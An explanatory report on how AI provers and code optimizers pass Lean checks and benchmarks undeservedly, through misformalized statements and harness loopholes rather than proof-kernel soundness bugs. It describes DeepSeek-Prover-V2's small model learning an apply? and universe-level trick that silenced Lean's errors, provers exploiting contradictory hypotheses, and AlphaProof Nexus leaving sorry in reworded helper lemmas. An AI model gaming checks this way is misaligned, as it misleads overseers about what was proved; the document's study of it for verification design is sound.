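# Why automated search finds flaws in specifications and harnesses before unsoundness in the checker

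## What are the specification, the checker and the harness, and what does it mean to find a flaw in one "first"?

A proof assistant is a program that checks each step of a mathematical proof written in a formal language. Lean is a widely used one, with a large shared library of mathematics called Mathlib. AI developers now use Lean to check proofs proposed by language models. If Lean accepts a proof, the model gets a point on a benchmark or a reward in reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that scores well. Programmers use a similar method to speed up code. A model proposes a faster version of a program, an automatic check compares it with the original, and a timer measures the gain.

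Exact checking is attractive because it rejects a proof with a missing step, even one written fluently enough to persuade a human grader. But a submission can pass an exact check without delivering what anybody wanted. The people who set the problem may have written down the wrong statement, the software around the check may have a loophole, or the checking program may accept a proof of something false. Automated search seems to find wrong statements and loopholes well before it finds errors in the checking program. Whether it really does, and why, depends on how one distinguishes these three kinds of flaw.

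### One proof, from the question to the reward

Take a school exercise: *a* is 4 and *b* is a third of *a*; show that *b* is 4/3. In Lean, someone might translate and prove it like this:

```lean
theorem third (a b : ℕ) (ha : a = 4) (hb : b = a / 3) : b = 4 / 3 := by
  rw [hb, ha]
```

Everything before `:=` is the formal statement. The rest is the proof, which here is a single tactic (a command that carries out a proof step). This tactic substitutes equals for equals.

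A component of Lean called the elaborator turns this text into a proof term, an expression in Lean's core logic that records every inference. To do this, it works out which division `/` stands for, runs the tactic and fills in what the author left implicit. The elaborator is a large program with bugs of its own, as Niels Voss pointed out in *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, a discussion among Lean users that Rute (2025) started. Those bugs should do little harm, because the proof kernel then checks the proof term. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, an online book, defines the proof kernel as having only the machinery it needs to construct expressions of Lean's logic and check them. According to Lean's reference manual, a bug in a tactic does not threaten the soundness of the system as a whole, because every tactic has to produce a term that the proof kernel accepts.

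A proof may also rest on axioms, which are statements that Lean accepts without proof. Three of them, `propext`, `Classical.choice` and `Quot.sound`, belong to Lean's standard logic. Users can declare others, including false ones. The placeholder `sorry` stands in for a missing proof. Lean accepts a theorem that uses it, but prints a warning and records the gap as an axiom called `sorryAx`. The command `#print axioms` lists the axioms a theorem depends on, so it normally exposes the gap.

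After Lean prints its messages, a script has to read them and decide whether to accept the proof. Hatfield (2026) described one such script for proofs by language models. It compiles each file with warnings turned into errors, looks for 19 forbidden words (`sorry` among them) and checks the list of axioms. In a training run, the decision from a script like this becomes a number, typically 1 for accepted and 0 for rejected, and the training procedure receives only that number.

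The specification is the formal statement together with every definition it relies on, including Lean's definitions of ℕ and `/`. The checker is the program whose acceptance counts as proof that the specification holds, which in Lean is the proof kernel. The harness is everything around the checker that supplies its input, reads its output or turns that output into a reward. Lean's elaborator translates the statement into the specification that the kernel receives. It also translates the proof into a candidate that the kernel must still check, and in that role it belongs to the harness.

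Every program in the chain worked correctly and Lean accepts the theorem above, but its specification is flawed because it does not express the exercise. In *why doesn't this fail?*, rzeta0 (2024) posted a nearly identical example to a beginners' forum and asked why Lean raised neither an error nor a warning. The answer was that division on natural numbers rounds down, so 4/3 is 1. From the same hypotheses one can prove that 3 × *b* is 3, where the exercise gives 4. Lean's *Natural numbers* gives a similar example, in which 10/4 evaluates to 2 for natural numbers and to 2.5 for floating-point numbers. Lean users call a statement that fails to express what was intended a misformalization, and published benchmarks have contained them too.

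A script that checks only whether the build succeeded has a harness flaw. If the proof is replaced with `sorry`, Lean still compiles the file, prints a warning and finishes the build, so the script records the problem as solved. People can make the same mistake when reading Lean's editor, which shows blue double check marks beside a proved theorem even if it depends on another theorem whose proof is `sorry`.

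A flaw in the checker is a soundness bug, an error that makes the proof kernel accept a proof of a false statement. `False` is Lean's name for a contradiction, and any statement follows from it. To show the danger of careless axioms, Lean's developers declare `False` as an axiom and derive 2 = 5 in one line. In that example, `#print axioms` lists the added axiom. But if someone used a soundness bug to prove `False` with no extra axiom, the same line would prove 2 = 5 and Hatfield's script would not detect a problem. Such bugs occur in practice. The essay *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* counts 9 open and 74 closed reports of proofs of false in the issue tracker of Agda, another proof assistant, and Lean's developers repaired several soundness bugs in the summer of 2026.

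### The same layers in code optimization

Suppose the task is to speed up a GPU routine, a small program that runs on a graphics processor. (The literature calls these CUDA or GPU kernels, which are unrelated to proof kernels.) This task has the same layers, as described below.

| Layer | Lean proof | Code optimization |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Formal statement and its definitions | Required behaviour, and the tolerance for numerical error |
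| Checker | Proof kernel | Equivalence check, or a set of tests |
| Harness | Compilation, axiom list, script, reward | Code that runs the routine, times it and computes the score |

The tolerance is needed because floating-point arithmetic rounds, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. If the tolerance is too loose, a routine that skips part of the work may satisfy the specification as written. It is a harness flaw if the timer stops before the graphics processor has finished, because a slow routine then looks fast.

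The middle row includes both exact checkers and tests. Exact checkers, such as proof kernels and formal equivalence checks, are meant to cover every case. Tests cover only some inputs, so a routine that is wrong on all the others can pass even if the testing code has no bugs. That is a weakness of the checker but not a soundness bug, because nobody promised that the tests were complete. The claim that soundness bugs come last applies only to exact checkers, so weak tests are not evidence for or against it.

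### How a careful check works

A harness's attack surface depends on which submitters it must guard against. Lean's developers distinguish honest submissions, whose authors want a valid proof but may make mistakes, from malicious ones, which exploit bugs or mislead the user. They put unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious class.

The worry is mostly about metaprograms, which are code in a Lean file that runs while Lean processes the file. A metaprogram can build terms or declarations and send them directly to the proof kernel, and it can also interfere with its surroundings. In the discussion that Rute began, Voss recalled that Jannis Limperg wrote a metaprogram in 2023 that produced a proof of `False` which `#print axioms` did not detect. Voss believes this inspired lean4checker, a tool that replays the proofs Lean has stored on disk through the proof kernel. Replaying catches a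 theorem that a metaprogram added without a kernel check, but it does not help if the submission has corrupted the stored files or taken over the machine.

For high-risk cases Lean's developers recommend Comparator, which the Lean FRO, the organisation behind Lean, originally built for a series of AI mathematics competitions. According to the documentation in Reservoir's *Comparator*, it works like this:

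1. A trusted person writes the theorem in a challenge file, with `sorry` in place of the proof. The solver hands in a separate file with the same theorem and an actual proof.
2. Comparator compiles each file in a sandbox, a restricted environment where running code can write to very few places.
3. A second tool, also in a sandbox, exports the compiled declarations and proof terms as data.
4. Comparator compares the two exports. Every declaration that the theorem's statement uses must be the same in both, so a solver cannot win by redefining addition. The proof may use only the axioms on a permitted list.
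5. Comparator replays the solver's export in the proof kernel and, if the user has switched this on, in an independent checker called nanoda.

Lean normally loads its compiled files straight into memory, where a crafted file could do damage. Comparator's developers use the export step to avoid loading them.

An independent checker is a second implementation of the same logic. Two examples are nanoda, written in Rust, and lean4lean, written in Lean itself. Carneiro (2026) reports in *Lean4Lean* that verifying lean4lean uncovered one soundness bug. Lean hosts the Lean Kernel Arena, which runs many such checkers on the same tests, including bad proofs that they should reject. A Comparator user who turns on nanoda has to assume only that at least one of nanoda and Lean's proof kernel is correct. This weaker assumption can still fail. Lean (2026) reports that Ramana Kumar wrote proof terms that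 exploited a bug in the proof kernel and an unrelated bug in nanoda at the same time.

Other tools divide the work similarly. SafeVerify, which Reservoir also lists, compares a compiled target file with a compiled solution and replays the proof. Axiom Math's *verify proof* returns an error if the submitted theorem differs from the expected one. The benchmark in Reservoir's *lean eval* separates the files a solver may edit from the trusted ones.

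None of this checks the specification. Comparator can establish that the solver proved the theorem in the challenge file, but not that the theorem says what the file's author meant. *Asking the Right Question* (Miranda, 2026) divides the labour in the same way, leaving the question to the human and the answer to the verifier. Comparator's documentation gives an example. A challenge can leave a definition open for the solver to fill, such as a proposition that is supposed to come out as true or false and must be equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. A solver can define the proposition as the Riemann hypothesis itself. The equivalence is then trivial, and the proof kernel rightly accepts it, but the proof doesn't show whether the hypothesis is true. The documentation therefore asks for an additional verifier, possibly a human one, whenever a challenge leaves a definition open.

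The exploits that get recorded therefore depend on which harness was in use. A model trained against a script that reads only the build status can easily find flaws in the harness. Comparator removes most of those flaws but doesn't fix any misformalizations.

### Where the borderline cases go

Some flaws sit between layers, and the ordering could come out differently depending on where one files them. Two questions settle the matter.

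- Does the trusted formal statement, with its definitions, express what its author meant? If it does not, the flaw is in the specification.
- If it does, did the proof kernel itself accept a proof of that statement which Lean's logic does not allow, with no axioms beyond the standard three and no help from compiled code? If so, the flaw is a soundness bug.

Any other undeserved pass is a harness flaw.

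Some soundness bugs reach much further than others. In the release notes for version 4.33.0, Lean (2026) distinguishes bugs that only a malicious metaprogram in the same process as the proof kernel can exploit from bugs that survive export, which get past Comparator unless an independent checker catches them. Both kinds are errors in the proof kernel, and both count as soundness bugs. The first kind adds little to an attacker's options, because a metaprogram in that position already has more direct ways to make Lean accept bad proofs, as Lean (2026) remarks about one such bug.

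A command that misreports axioms is a harness flaw under this rule. Limperg's proof of `False` passed because the command misreported its axioms. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns about submissions that redefine the natural numbers and then "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem. This is also a harness flaw if a correct statement existed and the script failed to compare the submission's statement with it.

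The tactic `native_decide` is harder to classify. It settles a question by running compiled code, which is fast, and the proof kernel accepts the result without checking it. Since version 4.29.0, Lean has recorded each such computation as a separate axiom. If the compiled code disagrees with the logical definition of the same function, a contradiction follows. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a case involving a one-byte slice of a string at an enormously high position. Lean's logical definition returned the empty string, while the compiled version returned the whole string. This makes an empty string equal to a non-empty one, and Fermat's Last Theorem follows from the contradiction. Trail of Bits stress that this is not a soundness issue in the proof kernel, and `#print axioms` does show the extra axiom. A harness that accepts the axiom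 relies on the compiler being correct, so the flaw counts as a flaw in the harness.

This choice favours the claim that search finds checker flaws last. Someone who deliberately permits `native_decide` could fairly argue that the compiler is then part of the checker, and would count more checker flaws, including some that are easier to find. But Lean's developers, Hatfield's script and the default advice to users all treat proofs that use it as needing special permission, so the narrower reading of "checker" matches what careful users rely on.

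The language runtime, the code that executes Lean programs, raises a similar problem for verified software. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attack on lean-zip, a compression library that AI agents wrote in Lean and proved correct. One of the main theorems is that decompressing a compressed file of less than a gigabyte returns the original. A Claude agent ran nearly 106 million fuzzing executions (runs on automatically mutated inputs) and found no memory vulnerability in the library's own Lean code, but found a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime and a crash in the part of lean-zip that reads archive headers. The buffer overflow is a harness flaw, because the theorem is still true of the function and the fault is in the code that executes it. The crash is a specification flaw, because no theorem covered how lean-zip reads headers.

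Whether a flaw belongs to the checker or the harness depends on the role the code plays. According to Lean's manual, the proof kernel and compiled code use the same fast arithmetic library to evaluate sums of natural numbers. An error in that library would be a soundness bug if it made the kernel accept a false equation, but a harness flaw if it only corrupted a running program.

### Three senses of "first"

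"Search finds specification and harness flaws first" can mean that they turn up earlier within a single search, that they turn up more often across many searches, or that each one costs less to find. In a simple enough model these come to the same thing. Suppose every attempt has a fixed, independent chance of hitting a flaw: $p_S$ for the specification, $p_H$ for the harness and $p_C$ for the checker, with at most one hit per attempt. The chance that the earliest hit is a soundness bug is

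$$\frac{p_C}{p_S + p_H + p_C}.$$

With invented values of one in a hundred, one in a thousand and one in a million, the chance that the first flaw found is a soundness bug is about 1 in 11,000. Soundness bugs are also found least often over many searches, and if every attempt takes the same effort, they take the most effort to find.

Real searches break the assumptions, partly because the chances vary from one target to the next. Thousands of formal statements are in circulation and any of them can be wrong, so misformalizations may dominate an overall count of flaws. But Mathlib's maintainers have closely checked its statement of the Riemann hypothesis, so $p_S$ may be close to zero in a search for a proof of it, and $p_H$ is also small under Comparator. A soundness bug could well be the first flaw found in such a search, even while soundness bugs remain the rarest kind overall.

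Flaws also differ in how much work they take to find, since auditing a proof kernel takes more work than checking a short statement for a rounding error. But a misformalization yields only one undeserved theorem, while a soundness bug that gives a proof of `False` makes every statement provable. A soundness bug can therefore take the most work to find and still be the easiest way to prove a thousand false theorems. Repairs also distort any count of flaws over time, because a harness flaw stops appearing in the record once someone fixes it.

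### Searching for solutions and searching for flaws

All of this depends on what the search is for. In solution search, a system looks for a proof or program that passes the check, with no instruction to look for flaws. Hatfield's runs were solution searches, in which a model got a list of problems and tried to prove them. In flaw search, the stated aim is to find an error in the specification, harness or checker. The attack on lean-zip was a flaw search, and so was the code review in which Trail of Bits, working with GPT-5.6, found the string bug.

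Lean users have long drawn a related distinction. In the discussion that Rute began, Timothy Chow distinguished between a state with almost unlimited resources, an AI model that is not malicious but is good at finding and exploiting subtle bugs, and a person who will not admit a mistake. He wanted anyone who designs a check to say which of these it should withstand. In the same discussion, Boris Alexeev suggested that misformalization is the biggest problem when nobody is trying to cheat. This is an experienced user's impression, given without a count, but it concerns solution search. It does not cover what a determined attacker would find.

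The flaws a search finds depend on where it is aimed. The lean-zip experiment could not have found a soundness bug in the proof kernel, because its author removed the theorems before the agent started and set it to attack the running program. The experiment found one runtime bug and one unverified parser, which is good evidence about the verified code but almost none about which layer's flaws are found first. If an auditor instead spends a month on the proof kernel's source code, any flaws they report will be soundness bugs.

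Whether a search counts as solution search depends on what the optimizer was told to do. A model told only to prove a theorem may start to inspect the script that grades it, and that still counts as solution search, because the ordering is supposed to predict, in large part, whether an optimizer drifts toward flaws without being asked.

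## What have automated provers exploited so far?

Much of what is known about this comes from a single release. At the end of April 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a language model trained to write Lean proofs, along with several hundred of its proofs. Lean users who went through the proofs over the next few days found a harness flaw that the model had learned to use and several problems with wrong specifications. One of them also briefly believed that the model had found a soundness bug. Later reports, up to May 2026, describe specification flaws that other provers ran into. Solution search did not get a false statement past the proof kernel in any of these cases.

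### Proofs with a hole in them

Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025) trained DeepSeek-Prover-V2 with reinforcement learning. In each round, the model wrote 32 candidate proofs for each of 256 problems, and a proof earned 1 if Lean verified it and 0 if not. An earlier training stage similarly added every proof that passed to the training data. A bad proof that passed would therefore have made the model more likely to write similar proofs.

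DeepSeek released a large model with 671 billion parameters and a small one with 7 billion. The large one solved 88.9% of the 244 test problems in miniF2F, a benchmark of school and olympiad problems, and 49 of the 658 problems in PutnamBench, which come from a competition for North American undergraduates. Oddly, the small model solved 13 Putnam problems that the large one had missed. Ren and colleagues presented this as a skill learned through reinforcement learning. The small model often used `Cardinal.toNat`, a Mathlib function that turns the size of a set into a natural number, and they printed two examples in an appendix.

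The examples turned out to be flawed. In *DeepSeek-Prover V2*, a discussion that Jiang (2025) started among Lean users, Wang Jingting pointed out that both proofs used the tactic `apply?` and did almost nothing else of substance. `apply?` is a search aid that a finished proof should not depend on. It searches the library for lemmas that might prove the current goal and prints them as suggestions. If none of them completes the proof, it closes the goal with `sorry` so that the user can keep working.

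Rute thought that either PutnamBench had misstated the problem or DeepSeek's checking script was faulty. A checking tool from the team behind Kimina-Prover, a rival model, classed the first Putnam proof as valid only with `sorry`. Auguste Poiroux ran all the released miniF2F proofs through Lean 4.9.0, the old version DeepSeek had used, and found nothing wrong. Then Pietro Monticone noticed that one of them also contained `apply?`. That proof was supposed to show that *n* non-negative numbers whose product is 1 add up to at least *n*. Lean 4.9.0 had compiled it without reporting the gap.

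### The suspected soundness bug

The miniF2F proof then seemed to pass a stricter check. Thomas Zhu had added `#print axioms` to the file while debugging it in a newer version of Lean, and its output did not include `sorryAx`. Rute told the group that an AI agent had probably found and exploited a bug in Lean, which he at first called a soundness bug.

Patrick Massot objected that the term has a precise meaning concerning the proof kernel, and that `#print axioms` is only a command for quick checks. Rute withdrew the term but still thought the problem was serious, because a student could use the same trick to cheat on a Lean assignment and few users run an external checker.

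Deming Xu's test showed that the group was looking at two bugs. He wrote a short "proof" of `False` containing an explicit `sorry` and ran `#print axioms` on it in two versions of Lean. Version 4.18.0 correctly listed `sorryAx`, but a pre-release of 4.19.0 listed no axioms. DeepSeek had used 4.9.0, so this fault could not explain why its script had passed the proofs, and there was no sign that the script ran `#print axioms` at all. Xu also tried to use the bad theorem to prove 1 + 1 = 3, but the proof kernel rejected this proof because it had no record of the theorem.

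In DeepSeek's bug, the warning was missing because Lean 4.9.0 never issued it. Zhu first guessed that other messages had hidden the warning. `apply?` had printed about 800 lines of suggestions for the miniF2F proof, and a tool that truncated long output would have lost anything after them. But Poiroux found that the interface passed on every message.

The next day Zhu (2025), in *apply? might suppress other warnings/errors*, posted a tiny proof of `False` that shows the flaw:

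```lean
theorem f : False := by
  have := Type*
  apply?
```

Lean sorts types into levels called universes, and a theorem must declare the levels it uses. `Type*` introduces a level that the statement of `f` does not mention, which is an error. `Cardinal.toNat` can also introduce one, less visibly, when nothing in the proof determines which universe the set belongs to.

1. `apply?` finds no lemma that works and fills the gap with a "synthetic" `sorry`. Lean normally inserts this kind of placeholder after it has already reported an error.
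2. Lean holds back later errors that involve such a placeholder, so that one mistake does not produce a page of complaints. Here it had reported no error in the first place.
3. The undeclared universe level causes an error, which Lean holds back for that reason. Lean drops the theorem, so the proof never reaches the proof kernel.
4. The usual warning about `sorry` does not appear either. The build finishes cleanly, and a script that only reads messages records a solved problem.

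The trick needs both `apply?` and an undeclared universe level. In Monticone's test in Lean 4.9.0, `apply?` alone produced the ordinary `sorry` warning. An undeclared universe level alone produces an error. Zhu traced the behaviour to Lean versions up to 4.12.0, so a newer version would have stopped the trick. Huajian Xin, who had worked on the previous model, DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, said that its checking script relied on warning messages and that he expected the new model's script did too.

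Rute (2025) summarized the diagnosis a few days later in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*. The bug was in Lean's front end and affected at least three proofs (the two printed Putnam proofs and the one in miniF2F). The proof kernel had checked none of them, so the bug was a harness flaw rather than a soundness bug.

The fault in `#print axioms` is also a harness flaw, but no model exploited it. From version 4.19.0, Lean could record a failed theorem in its general list of declarations but not in the proof kernel's list. `#print axioms` found the name in the first list, skipped it because it was missing from the second, and reported no axioms. Lean did print an error in these cases, so a script that checked for errors would still have rejected the file. Zhu found this bug by accident, because undeclared universe levels trigger both bugs and the miniF2F proof contained `Type*`.

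According to Rute's summary, building the files would not have caught DeepSeek's bad proofs. Rute calls lean4checker the gold standard in general, but on its own it would have missed them too, because Lean had not stored the theorem. In Lean 4.9.0, `#print axioms` would have caught them, but only because it reports that the theorem does not exist. A tool that Rob Lewis wrote for marking student homework would also have caught them, because it looks in the submission for each theorem on a reference list. Kim Morrison tried it on the miniF2F proof, and it reported that the declaration was missing.

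### What the flaw did to the scores

The exploit had very little effect on the large model's headline results. Xu ran `#print axioms` on all 439 of DeepSeek's released miniF2F proofs. Only the `apply?` proof and one other failed, and the other had run out of memory. SafeVerify's developer, who posts as GasStationManager, adapted that tool to Lean 4.9.0 and got the same result, and the proof that had run out of memory passed on a bigger machine. The one bad proof was in the validation half, so the 88.9% on the test half did not change. These checks could not have revealed a soundness bug, since they all rely on the proof kernel being correct.

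The large model's PutnamBench count did change, but because two problems were misformalized, not because of `apply?`. George Tsoukalas, who maintains the benchmark, ran SafeVerify on the model's proofs for all 49 problems, and every one passed, so `apply?` invalidated none of them. While comparing the formal and informal statements, he found small mistakes in two of the formal ones that made the problems much easier than they should have been. After he sent DeepSeek the corrected statements, the count fell to 47 of 657. *Goedel-Prover-V2*, the report on a later prover, also gives DeepSeek's record as 47.

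The small model fared worse. DeepSeek revised its paper in the summer of 2025 to acknowledge that this model had used the bug to pass several Putnam problems, as GasStationManager reported in the discussion that Jiang began. Ren and colleagues had first described the model's behavior as a discovered skill, but it was, at least in part, a way to get past the script.

It is less clear whether the large model did it too. According to the revised paper, the model's outputs show no sign of the behaviour. GasStationManager was sceptical because DeepSeek had removed the bad miniF2F proof from its release and lowered the large model's validation score by one problem. But according to the first version of the paper, the validation results accumulated during training, when a separate 7-billion-parameter prover was filling in the steps of longer proofs. The bad proof could have come from that prover.

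"Exploit" may be the wrong word, since a model that writes `apply?` when it can't find a proof has merely written a bad proof. Zhu at first took the `apply?` problem and the strange universe levels to be a coincidence. He changed his mind when he saw that the small model was introducing `Cardinal.toNat` for no apparent reason, and that this function seemed to trigger the silencing of errors. Two unrelated ingredients that work only together are unlikely to keep appearing by chance. Reward for passing proofs explains the pattern much better, and it doesn't require the model to understand the bug. Xin had seen no `apply?` in the proofs of DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5. The trick stayed fairly rare even in the new model because of how reward shapes training.

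Rute mentioned a small precedent from his earlier project, Graph2Tac, which had run into an axiom asserting `False` that his team had not thought to check for.

### Proofs of the wrong statement

Other proofs from the same model passed every check because they were valid. The trouble was in what they proved. In *ProverBench*, another discussion that Rute (2025) started, Zhu described the miniF2F test problem `mathd_algebra_275`. In ordinary notation, it gives

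$$\left(\sqrt[4]{11}\right)^{3x-3} = \frac{1}{5}$$

and asks for $\left(\sqrt[4]{11}\right)^{6x+2}$. Since $6x+2 = 2(3x-3)+8$, the answer is $\left(\tfrac{1}{5}\right)^2 \cdot 11^2 = \tfrac{121}{25}$.

The Lean version writes the fourth root as `(11 : ℝ) ^ (1 / 4)`. The 11 is a real number, but Lean parses the exponent as a division of natural numbers, which rounds down to 0. The "fourth root" is therefore 1, every power of it is 1, and the hypothesis reduces to 1 = 1/5. One tactic is enough to finish the proof from that contradiction. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 used `exfalso`, the tactic for arguing from a contradiction. Kimina-Prover did not solve the problem.

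Zhu suggested that DeepSeek's model may have learned in training to recognise and exploit mistakes of this kind. A single benchmark problem is thin evidence for that, since a prover that routinely simplifies its hypotheses would find the contradiction without having learned anything about misformalization. The comparison with Kimina-Prover does show that a flawed statement helps only a prover that happens to try a step that exploits the flaw. One model can therefore score higher than another on a benchmark because of a proof with no mathematical content.

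ProverBench, a set of 325 problems that DeepSeek released with the model, had more serious faults. Alex Meiburg estimated that about a third of its problems declare axioms. One exercise concerns a linear function *T* from pairs of integers to integers, with *T*(1, 0) = 3 and *T*(0, 1) = −5. The Lean version declares these two facts as axioms about an arbitrary *T*, which implies that every such function sends (1, 0) to 3, even the one that sends everything to 0. Eric Wieser derived `False` from these axioms in one line.

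The fault is in the specification, because the people who set the problem wrote the axioms. A script that allowed only Lean's three standard axioms would have rejected the proofs that relied on those axioms, but it would also have rejected legitimate proofs of the same problems. Rute thought that DeepSeek's model might have raised its score, which was 59.1% at best, by "solving" some of these problems from the contradiction. DeepSeek had not released those solutions, so nobody in the discussion could check. The evidence is more direct for CombiBench, a benchmark of combinatorics problems. Rute noted in August 2025 that DeepSeek's revised paper includes an example of the model exploiting inconsistent hypotheses in the problem `imosl_2011_c6`.

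### The same mistakes in research mathematics

Flawed specifications occur in mathematicians' own projects as well as in benchmarks, which are often put together in a hurry. Tao (2026), in *A small cautionary tale with autoformalization*, reports a case from a collaborative project that formalizes results about prime numbers. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, translated an inequality the project needed from written mathematics into Lean, and Tao says he did not review the translation closely enough. It compiled and looked right, and AlphaProof, a prover from Google DeepMind, proved it very quickly.

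Another contributor then noticed that the statement used natural-number division in several places. The term $n^{3/2}$ had become $n^1$, because 3/2 rounds down to 1. Tao approved a correction, removed the proof and reopened the task. He remarks that a human formalizer might have noticed that the lemma was suspiciously easy or oddly stated, but an automated tool may not.

Tao considers this a minor delay, arguing that the mistake would have come to light once somebody tried to use the lemma elsewhere in the project. That safeguard depends on somebody needing the result. Nobody normally builds on a benchmark problem, which may be why the error in `mathd_algebra_275` lasted long enough for two leading teams to miss it.

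Sometimes the informal question is already ambiguous. Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, describe AlphaProof Nexus, a Google DeepMind framework in which language models write Lean proofs and revise them in response to compiler errors. Given Lean versions of 353 open problems from a list of questions by the mathematician Paul Erdős and his collaborators, it solved nine. For two of these, problems 125 and 741(i), its first proofs used an unintended reading of the word "density".

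Problem 125 is about sums of two kinds of whole number: those with only the digits 0 and 1 in base 3, and those with only the digits 0 and 1 in base 4. Call the set of all such sums *S*. The question is whether *S* has positive density, and that depends on the proportion

$$d_N = \frac{|S \cap [1, N]|}{N}$$

as *N* grows. The natural density of *S* is the limit of $d_N$, if there is one. The lower density is the limit inferior, roughly the lowest level to which $d_N$ keeps returning, and it always exists. If $d_N$ swung between 0.2 and 0.4 forever, the lower density would be positive but there would be no natural density. A negative answer is therefore easier to prove for natural density, because showing that $d_N$ never settles down is enough. For lower density one has to show that $d_N$ comes as close to zero as one likes, again and again.

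After the system found proofs for natural density, which was not the intended reading, the maintainers of the problems changed "density" to "lower density" in problem 125 and to "upper density" in 741(i). The system then solved both corrected versions. For 125, it showed that the lower density is zero, using the fact that some powers of 3 lie close to powers of 4. This counts against the idea that such systems get results on open problems only where a mistake has made the problem easy, though two problems are too few to settle it.

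A problem from a list by the mathematician Ben Green asks whether two classes of functions coincide. The system answered a version with real-valued functions, but Green explained that he had meant complex-valued ones. The system made no immediate progress on the intended version. Numerical experiments then suggested a counterexample, which the researchers stated in Lean and the system proved correct.

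For a third set of problems, Tsoukalas and colleagues had Gemini, Google's language model, translate 492 open questions about integer sequences into Lean. As a precaution, the system had to prove "test lemmas" before trying a conjecture, confirming that the formal definition gave the right first few terms. This catches a wrongly defined sequence but not a mistranslated claim about a correctly defined one, so people still reviewed the results. The paper's total of 44 proved conjectures includes only those that passed the review.

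Their failed runs also include behavior similar to the `apply?` case. The system often moved the whole difficulty of a problem into one helper lemma that slightly reworded the original theorem, and left `sorry` as its proof. It did this despite instructions not to. AlphaProof Nexus accepts only proofs without `sorry`, so these attempts counted as failures.

### How many of the published results hold up?

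Individual cases are found when somebody happens to look, so they are weak evidence of how common the problem is. Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu audited the published proofs of three provers more systematically in *ProofGate* (2026). They listed the axioms behind each proof, searched for counterexamples and forbidden tactics, and scored how well each formal statement matched its informal original.

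Of the 635 proofs checked, 438 came from DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and 197 from Kimina-Prover. None used `sorry`. Eleven of Kimina-Prover's relied on `native_decide`, a tactic that requires trust in compiled code, and the other 624 used only Lean's standard axioms. Nobody has shown that any of the eleven theorems is false, so these proofs are not known exploits. DeepSeek's clean record partly reflects the earlier clean-up, which removed the `apply?` proof from the 439 miniF2F proofs in its original release.

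Yang and colleagues found that the "released proofs" for miniF2F from the third prover, Goedel-Prover-V2, were the benchmark's own statements with `sorry` still in place, so there were no proofs to check. *Goedel-Prover-V2* reports a miniF2F score of 90.4%, which may well be right, but outsiders cannot confirm it from the release.

The statements did less well. Using an embedding model, which turns texts with similar meanings into similar lists of numbers, Yang and colleagues scored 15.2% of DeepSeek's miniF2F test items as misaligned with the informal problem. They note that this is within 1.2 percentage points of the rate human experts found in another study. Similar rates don't mean that the two methods flag the same problems, however. An embedding score may also miss the mistakes that provers have exploited. In `mathd_algebra_275`, for example, the Lean text looks almost exactly like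 the original formula, and the error is in how Lean interprets one slash.

*miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, a November 2025 review of the benchmark, reported discrepancies between the formal and informal statements in more than half of the problems. Much of the gap between this figure and 15% probably comes from how each study defines a mismatch. Some may also come from the version of miniF2F used, since several circulate with different corrections.

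Neither figure is the share of problems that a prover can pass undeservedly, because a misaligned statement is not always an easier one. Some are false, so no prover can solve them (short of a soundness bug). One ProverBench problem makes a claim about every prime *p* but forgets that 2 is prime, and the claim fails there. Others are true but harder than the original. Xu gave the example of `amc12b_2021_p3`, a miniF2F problem that asks for a proof that *x* = 3/4 if

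$$2 + \cfrac{1}{1 + \cfrac{1}{2 + \cfrac{2}{3 + x}}} = \frac{144}{53}.$$

On paper, one can ignore values of *x* that make a denominator zero. Lean defines division by zero as 0, so the left side still has a value at *x* = −3, −4 and −11/3, where it equals 8/3, 3 and 2. None of these equals 144/53, so the theorem is still true, but a proof has to handle each case. Xu could not get DeepSeek's model to prove it, but proved it himself by splitting into cases.

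In his summary for DeepSeek, Rute guessed that miniF2F had more false statements than ones with contradictory hypotheses, and that a corrected version might raise a model's score. Joseph Myers similarly said that some of the PutnamBench problems DeepSeek's model failed to solve were probably false as stated. Tsoukalas's count is therefore the best available measure of undeserved passes, because he checked whether the mistakes in solved problems had made them easier. He found 2 in 49, or about 4%. The `apply?` flaw accounts for 1 in 439 of the miniF2F proofs, or about 0.2%. These tiny counts come from different benchmarks, so they are only weak evidence that specification flaws outnumber harness flaws, and the small model's Putnam proofs suggest the opposite.

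The cases in which a prover actually passed a check without the intended result are these:

| Layer | Prover | Problem | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness | DeepSeek-Prover-V2, small model | Several PutnamBench problems | `apply?` and an undeclared universe level silenced Lean's errors |
| Harness | DeepSeek-Prover-V2, size uncertain | One miniF2F validation problem | The same |
| Specification | DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | `mathd_algebra_275` in miniF2F | 1/4 rounded down to 0, so the hypothesis was contradictory |
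| Specification | DeepSeek-Prover-V2, large model | 2 of the 49 PutnamBench problems solved | Mistakes made the statements much easier |
| Specification | DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | `imosl_2011_c6` in CombiBench | Inconsistent hypotheses |
| Specification | AlphaProof | Inequality in a prime number project | 3/2 rounded down to 1 |
| Specification | AlphaProof Nexus | Erdős problems 125 and 741(i) | "Density" read as natural density |
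| Specification | AlphaProof Nexus | Problem 57 on Green's list | Real-valued functions in place of complex-valued ones |
| Checker | None | None | No reported case |

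## What has automated code optimization exploited so far?

A prover gets the same point whether or not it deserves it. In code optimization the score is usually the speed-up, so a cheat can score far higher than a real improvement. For example, a routine that computes nothing can look a hundred times faster than the original. Since February 2025, researchers have reported many such cheats in attempts to speed up GPU routines. None of the cases described below involves a soundness bug, but GPU routines are usually checked with tests, so there was no exact checker to break.

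### How the usual check works

Most of the cases come from KernelBench, a benchmark developed at Stanford University. It has 250 tasks written in PyTorch, a Python library for machine learning, ranging from single matrix operations to whole neural networks. The model has to write a GPU routine that produces the same output in less time. A typical harness then works like this:

1. It compiles the candidate and loads it alongside the reference, which is the original PyTorch code.
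2. It draws random inputs and runs both programs on them.
3. It compares the outputs number by number. If the reference gives $r_i$ and the candidate gives $k_i$, the candidate passes when $|k_i - r_i| \le t + t\,|r_i|$ for every $i$, where $t$ is the tolerance.
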